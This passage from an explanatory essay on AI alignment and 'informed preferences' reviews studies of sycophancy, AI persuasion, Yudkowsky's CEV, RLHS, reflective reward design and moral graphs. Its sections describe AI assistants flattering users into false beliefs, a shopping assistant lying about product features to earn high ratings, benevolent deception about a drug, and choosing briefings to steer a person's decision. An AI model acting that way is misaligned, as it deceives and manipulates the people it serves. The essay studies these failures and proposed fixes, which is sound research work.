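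In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average, even where people seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was lower than average where people had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it. Users apparently gave lower ratings for mistakes they noticed, so the ratings don't help identify mistakes they missed.

### Telling people what they want to hear

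An AI can also fail by leaving people's mistakes uncorrected. If Ruth says she would be a terrible mother and the AI agrees to be supportive, it hasn't imposed its values on her, but it hasn't informed her either. Researchers call this sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as agreeing when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance, so agreeing with someone who is right doesn't count.

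Researchers tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement. Showing a model a profile of the user just before the message raised its rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation containing personal details also raised the rate, even if the details were about someone else. Human ratings seem to have been only a weak cause. In three large collections of ratings, people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often when agreeing was appropriate.

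This is awkward for informed preferences, because an AI needs to know a lot about Ruth to work out what she would want. Knowing more about her opinions may make it more likely to conclude that she would keep them if she were informed. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, personal information barely made the models more persuasive. The two sets of experiments used different models and measures, but together they suggest that a detailed profile currently does more to make an AI give in to someone than to help it change their mind.

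Sycophancy and steering can also occur together. Of the strategies Jones and colleagues examined, flattery was most strongly linked to successful persuasion. In the Claude conversations, false beliefs came mostly from the AI enthusiastically confirming what people already suspected, and seldom from the AI inventing things. A person with a vague worry that a colleague was spying on them could end up certain of it, far beyond what the evidence supported, even though the AI had added no view of its own.

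### If nobody tells Ruth anything

In all the persuasion experiments, real people heard the arguments and could question or forget them, and mostly they forgot. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A superintelligent AI that works out Ruth's informed preference by simulation might never tell her anything. Unless the simulation includes her going home to her friends and her usual newspaper, the AI could act on a change of mind that would have worn off in the real Ruth within months.

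We also can't infer much about decisions like hers from the size of the measured effects. The conversations were short and mostly about public policy, on which many people don't have firm opinions. Ruth has presumably thought about children far more than most people have thought about planning law, so a 14-minute conversation might hardly change her view. But a simulated Ruth could listen for 1,000 years, and no experiment has measured the effect of listening for that long.

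A superintelligent AI might be much better at modelling people. If there is a fact about how Ruth would react to learning something, a better model of her would leave fewer gaps for the AI to fill with its own opinions. The simulated debates used older models, so they may exaggerate this kind of drift. But better modelling wouldn't help the AI choose between the two briefings, because it would correctly predict that Ruth would answer differently after each one. It also wouldn't solve the related problem that the order in which Ruth learns things may affect what she ends up wanting.

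A human advisor who tells Ruth about her leave but forgets to mention her colleagues' promotions may have no idea how this will affect her answer. An AI that could predict her response to all 36 balanced briefings would know which nine would make her want a child, so by choosing a briefing it would be choosing her answer. If it picked one at random, she would have a one in four chance of wanting a child, and her answer would depend on the draw rather than on anything about her.

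## How could an AI use informed preferences without replacing the person's judgement?

An AI that can predict how Ruth would respond to every briefing can't give her one without influencing her answer. But its designers can limit what it does with its predictions and leave more of the decision to her.

### Stopping and steering

Yudkowsky recommends that someone helping a friend not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He thinks people are too unreliable at working out what others would want, and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. He allows that society makes exceptions, such as for parents and children, but he calls them dangerous.

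Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligent helper needs different precautions. In his example, a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, Fred angrily orders it to stop arguing, and it grants the wish, which kills him. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred such a genie and shooting him. So a very powerful AI can't do whatever a person insists on, and its designers need some other way to limit how far it acts on its own forecasts.

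In CEV, that limit is the rule that distance weakens "do this" faster than "don't do that". Suppose the AI acts on a wish only if its force is at least 0.2. Each step from short to medium to long distance halves the force of "don't do that" but divides the force of "do this" by ten:

| Distance | Force of "don't do that" | Force of "do this" |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.1 |
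| Long | 0.25 | 0.01 |

With these invented numbers, a future self that Ruth couldn't understand could stop the AI from acting, but only a future self she would readily agree with could get it to act.

Yudkowsky would require less agreement to avoid a narrow range of futures than to steer into such a range, because forbidding something usually leaves more options open. If there are 1,000 possible futures, ruling one out leaves 999, while insisting on one eliminates all the others.

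This works less well when there are only two options. Galaxy Joe warned Joe that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Joe's only alternative was to build the machines, so a veto on the puppies would have been an order to build them. Ruth's decision is similar, because at some point a veto on having a child becomes an instruction to remain childless.

It also matters whether the veto stops the AI or the person. If a distant forecast keeps the AI from rearranging Ruth's career, she loses little. If it allows the AI to prevent her from having a child, the AI has overruled her in favour of a version of herself she can't understand. Yudkowsky was describing an AI acting for humanity as a whole, which might well have to stop some people from doing things. For an AI that advises one person, letting distant forecasts restrain only the AI seems safer. It could then refuse to grant Fred's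 fatal wish without locking him in his house.

The drawback is that the AI will ignore some good advice. A future Ruth might be right that the present Ruth should do something she can't yet see the point of, and the AI would have to wait until she could.

### Asking people to explain themselves

An AI needs forecasts less if it can inform real people and ask them what they want. Sometimes a hypothetical question is enough. *Position* recommends asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs were false, although it warns that their existing beliefs may still distort the answer. Fred could easily answer such a question about the boxes, because he knows why he wants the box with the diamond.

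People often find it hard to say what they want. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested whether a conversation with a language model would help. In their main study, 21 people watched a simulated agent collect apples and rubbish on a small grid, where each agent owned an orchard, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. After each person explained their judgements of a few examples, the model guessed which features they were relying on and suggested others they might consider. The person could then revise their answers. The system then asked about the example it was least sure of, and used the whole conversation to predict the person's other judgements.

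The system that used discussion made predictions that were 68 per cent accurate, compared with 59 per cent for a system that had examples and explanations but no discussion. In a second study, nine people decided whether a self-driving car should swerve, and the accuracies were 65 and 53 per cent.

People meant quite different things by "respectful". One participant considered only whether the agent stayed in its own part of the grid, while three others used seven features each. A conventional model trained on everyone's answers did no better than chance. People agreed more about the car, where a conventional model trained on 30 examples from each person reached 79 per cent, well above the conversational system. Conversation therefore seems most useful where people differ and examples are scarce.

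But the conversation also led several people to revise their idea of respect, after the system suggested features they hadn't thought of. Blair and colleagues see this as evidence of the value of reflection, and they may be right. However, people judged the test examples after talking to the system, so part of its advantage may have come from shaping the answers it then predicted. If an AI kept asking Ruth whether she had considered being lonely in old age, it might become quite good at predicting her answer, partly by influencing it. Researchers could test for this by having several systems suggest different features to similar people and checking whether those people's judgements diverged.

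### Letting people correct the AI

Ruth would be better off if she could see what the AI had concluded about her. Choices alone don't reveal a person's reasons, so *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) lets people correct what a model infers from their choices.

Their method has a language model suggest reasons people might have for choices of a certain kind, then group these into a few named dimensions, such as how emotional a film is. After each choice, the system shows the person what it has inferred about three of the dimensions, and the person can correct it. It then looks for a set of weights *θ*, one for each dimension, that makes this total as small as possible:

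$$-\sum_t \log P(\text{choice}_t \mid \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2 \;+\; \frac{\mu}{2}\,\|\theta - \bar{\theta}\|^2$$

The first term is small when the weights make the person's actual choices likely, and the second discourages extreme weights. The third pulls the weights towards $\bar{\theta}$, the weights that the person's corrections imply. The number *μ* controls how much the corrections count relative to the choices.

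Suppose the AI infers from Ruth's tears over a friend's baby that she wants a child, and she crosses this out. If *μ* is high, the AI will mostly take her word for it, but if *μ* is low, her later behaviour can easily outweigh what she said. Whoever sets *μ* decides how much the AI believes what people say about themselves. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the value they used in their study of moral dilemmas was too high to give the most accurate predictions.

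That study had 450 participants, and a parallel study of films had 449. Each person made 20 choices. The researchers measured how many percentage points each feature of the method added to the accuracy of the predictions:

| Change to the method | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Using named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Also letting people confirm or remove each inference | +4.5 | −0.7 |
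| Also letting people choose how strongly each applied | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The small loss for films was not statistically significant. In every version, people preferred the description of themselves that took account of their corrections, including the film version in which the corrections did not improve accuracy. Perhaps people were describing the taste in films they would like to have. Someone might remove "loves action films" from their description but keep choosing action films. It is hard to know whether an AI should then follow the correction or the choices, and the person's approval of the description doesn't settle it.

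Nobody in these experiments learned anything new about the films or the dilemmas. The method lets people correct the AI when it is wrong about them, which addresses the worry that the AI will treat an insight as a bias, but it doesn't correct people's own mistakes about the world.

### Asking again after the outcome

Another way to inform people is to let them see the results of a decision before they rate the advice. Training an AI on the ratings people give straight after a conversation rewards it for winning them over. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem using an AI shopping assistant. Each customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but has to ask the assistant which products have it.

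A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. So someone who pays $1,000 when a suitable television is available for $800 scores 0.8.

Suppose the assistant falsely says that the cheapest television has 8K resolution, and the customer is 90 per cent convinced. The customer expects a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and gives the assistant a high rating, but the real score will be −1. Liang and colleagues propose having another model simulate the purchase and show the result before anyone rates the assistant. The false claim then doesn't raise the assistant's rating, as long as the simulation doesn't rely on what the assistant said. This holds even if the simulation contains mistakes, because the assistant can't exploit them by misleading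 the customer.

Language models played the customers during the assistants' training, and 200 people took part in the later test. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Those who bought a product learned whether it had the feature they needed, and could return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
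|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two assistants at first, so you couldn't tell from their immediate ratings that one assistant was leaving them worse off than if they had bought nothing.

This is a good response to the incentive problem in Ruth's case, where an AI could earn more reward by writing a briefing that put her off having a child. But the shopping test had a right answer because the researchers told each participant which feature they needed, and nobody can tell Ruth what she needs from motherhood. A simulation would have to show her scenes from a life with a daughter, and choosing the scenes raises the same problems as choosing the facts. If the rating came from a simulated Ruth who had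 lived that life, she would be rating as a mother, and might be glad she had a child whatever the AI had told her.

People also can't recognise mistakes in hindsight if those mistakes never come to light, as with Fred's piece of glass. Participants who didn't buy anything learned no more about what they had turned down.

### Steps that people judge wiser

People might find a long extrapolation easier to trust if they could check each step. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that CEV treats people as black boxes, with an AI observing their behaviour and simulating what they might want. They propose a *moral graph*, a map of people's values with arrows pointing to those they consider wiser.

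"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" used GPT-4 to build a moral graph, a map of which values people consider wiser than others in a given situation. GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans about how a chatbot should respond to a difficult request, such as a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion. Many people began with a slogan. GPT-4 asked what they had paid attention to in their own choices, then wrote a short card describing the value behind their answer. One person might want to help the girl find someone with more life experience to talk to. The cards left out anything people valued only as a means to something else.

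GPT-4 then wrote stories about imaginary people who had moved from one value to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. A person counted as wiser if the new value clarified what was important about the old one, or balanced it with something else that mattered, so that they no longer needed the old one. Where most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. They ranked the values with PageRank, which passes support along the arrows, so if people think A is wiser than B, and D is wiser than A, the support for A also counts towards D.

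The resulting graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small loop. After seeing where their own value had ended up, 89 per cent of participants thought its position was fair. Women who had considered an abortion most often expressed a value that the researchers called "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this value slipped slightly in a simple count of votes but rose to the top of the PageRank ranking, although nobody had told the system to treat these women as experts. This is some evidence that the method can recognise relevant experience, but it comes from one value on one topic.

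A moral graph gives an AI a way to tell an improvement in someone's values from a mere change, which facts alone don't provide. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could propose new values and arrows for people to check. Galaxy Joe would then need to lead people from the puppies to the machines through a series of values they could understand, instead of asking them to take his word.

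Small steps can still add up to a large change that most people would not fully accept, even when each step has broad support. If nine people in ten accept each of ten steps, independently of the others, only about 35 per cent accept all ten. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence supports combining judgements over only about one step.

The stories may also help persuade people, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers accept that GPT-4's biases could affect the results. A good check would be to tell other people the same story in reverse and see whether they also thought the character had become wiser.

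The graph can't show what Ruth herself would come to value, because a majority decides where the arrows go. But she could look up people who once valued independence as she does, find out what they came to value instead and why, and decide whether their reasons apply to her.

### Can anyone skip the experience?

Klingefjord and colleagues think people become familiar with a value only by regularly acting on it. But they also found that participants could assess changes in values they had never gone through themselves. Both can be true if judging a change takes less familiarity than making it.

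On a stricter view, Ruth's informed preference has authority only if she has actually formed it, so she has to go through the experience and the reflection herself, and a forecast of where she would end up is no substitute. That requirement would solve the problem of choosing between different routes to full information, since she would take only one of them, but it wouldn't show that she had taken the best one.

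The stricter view gives an AI a good reason to be patient when a decision can wait. But it is little help with decisions that have to come before the experience, such as Ruth's. The AI could help her arrange to look after a friend's baby for a week, which would teach her a lot about what the nights are like but perhaps not much about loving a daughter.

### A grammar for values

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) extend this work from individual AI systems to the companies, markets and governments around them. They worry that information about what people value gets lost as it passes through these institutions. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" for a platform and quarterly revenue for its investors, and neither number shows what the user wanted.

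They think correcting preferences for missing information doesn't solve this, because someone has to decide what "full information" includes, just as someone had to decide which facts were relevant to Ruth. There are also infinitely many possible comparisons, so researchers need a view of what people value in order to choose which ones to ask about.

Edelman and colleagues recommend "thick" models, which record why people value things and how their values fit together. They compare such a model to a grammar, which makes sentences possible without determining their content. For example, when honesty and tact conflict, respect for the other person may explain when each should come first. A person could recognise this explanation as an improvement by their own standards.

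Even a grammar excludes some things, though. Edelman and colleagues would leave out acquiring wealth because they consider it merely instrumental, but some people may want to be rich for its own sake. An AI using such a model would also have to decide whether Ruth's free evenings are a passing taste or part of how she wants to live. The researchers describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

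### Limits that a forecast cannot override

The designs so far are meant to improve the AI's account of what people want. *Position* would add limits that apply regardless of that account. The AI's objective is competence, which includes understanding reality well enough to solve the person's actual problem. The AI must also be accurate, honest and lawful, and it can't relax these constraints to better meet its objective. If no useful response satisfies them all, it refuses.

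Suppose Ron now knows that drug A is better but is reluctant to take it. There is an 80 per cent chance that he will take it if the AI is honest about how well the drug works, and a 95 per cent chance if the AI exaggerates. An AI that cared only about his recovery would exaggerate. An AI that followed his informed preference might do the same, because a fully informed Ron who wanted above all to get well might want his ordinary self deceived. Under the constraints, the AI may not lie, however much good it would do, and has to choose the most effective honest thing to say.

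*Position* treats flattery and benevolent deception as counterparts, since flattery deceives people to win their approval and benevolent deception does so to improve their lives. CEV has no firm rule against benevolent deception, so an AI following it would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity would endorse doing so.

These constraints help less with selective briefings. *Position* counts an AI as dishonest if it strategically leaves things out to win approval, but lets it choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest doctor would. An AI would break this rule if it gave Ruth the favourable briefing to please her, but probably not if it gave her the same briefing because it thought her leave mattered more than her colleagues' promotions.

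### Who sets the limits?

Critics could say that accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness are the values of one tradition, the modern West's. *Position* grants that its defence comes from within a tradition, but argues that each of the four can be judged by something other than people's preferences. Accuracy is judged against reality, competence by results, honesty by what the AI itself believes, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone. All four are also useful for almost any goal.

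This reply is convincing for accuracy but weaker for competence, because somebody has to choose which results count. *Position* says that the user's goal decides, but Ruth's goal is what we were trying to find out. Lawfulness is difficult too, since authorities can apply an unjust law predictably. *Position* says that supporting the rule of law doesn't mean obeying every statute, which is sensible but requires someone to judge which statutes to resist. It asks developers to publish the limits and the reasons for them, and to let the people affected challenge them. That would make the limits easier to contest, though the developers would still write the first draft.

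The limits also leave most personal decisions open. For example, having a child and not having one are both lawful, and an AI can be honest and accurate about either. *Position* treats such questions as legitimate trade-offs on which an AI should adapt to people's values, and calls for research on systems that learn "what humans would prefer given accurate information about consequences". So although *Position* rejects human preferences as the target for AI, it still relies on something very close to informed preferences within its limits.

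### Rules in ordinary language

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic has trained models on a list of principles called a constitution, and OpenAI has a document called the Model Spec. Edelman and colleagues criticise this approach because plain text doesn't determine how the principles relate to each other. They imagine a student who asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam. An AI instructed to be helpful might provide the answers, refuse so that the student learns more, or explain the ideas without answering the questions.

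Instructing the AI to do whatever the user would endorse on reflection wouldn't settle the student's case. After an hour's reflection the student might still want the answers, but after a year of working in the field they might wish they had learned the subject. The instruction doesn't specify how long the reflection lasts or what the student learns during it, so the AI would fill in those details from its training.

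Klingefjord and colleagues consider a similar idea, in which developers ask a model to judge its answers by a vague word such as "wise" and rely on what it has learned about wisdom. They think this could work, but nobody would know which values the model was applying or whether they were the best available. A narrower rule would be easier to check. For example, the AI could tell the student what it thinks they are overlooking and then let them decide. Anyone reading the conversation could see whether it had done so.

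### Doing without a hypothetical self

Some researchers would abandon preferences as the target. According to *Position*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose aligning AI with standards negotiated by everyone it affects. *Positive Alignment* adds that, on this approach, standards suited to the AI's role can sometimes override what a person prefers. An AI advising Ruth might have to meet the standards of a good advisor, such as telling her important facts, asking what matters to her and not pushing her towards a decision. It could do this without working out what a fully informed Ruth would want, so it would avoid the problems of impossible minds and conflicting routes to full information.

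*Position* objects that people with harmful values would take part in the negotiation and might get those values accepted. The proposal also probably cannot leave out informed preferences entirely, because standards for advisors presumably have to say which facts are important enough to mention, and a natural test is whether a fact might change the person's mind. Informed preferences would then affect what the AI did, but only as one consideration in giving good advice.

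*Positive Alignment*, whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI should aim at human flourishing, but that people should decide for themselves what flourishing means. It distinguishes guidance that people have consented to from goals that experts impose on them. Some people may want an AI that just follows instructions, while others may authorise one to hold them to their longer-term goals, much as people hire a doctor or lawyer for expert judgement but keep the final choice.

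This gives people more control than any forecast of their informed preferences would. Ruth could let the AI correct her about her leave without letting it plan her family, and she could give it more freedom later if she liked the results. But she would have to consent before knowing how the guidance would affect her, and the people who most need their mistakes corrected may never agree to it.
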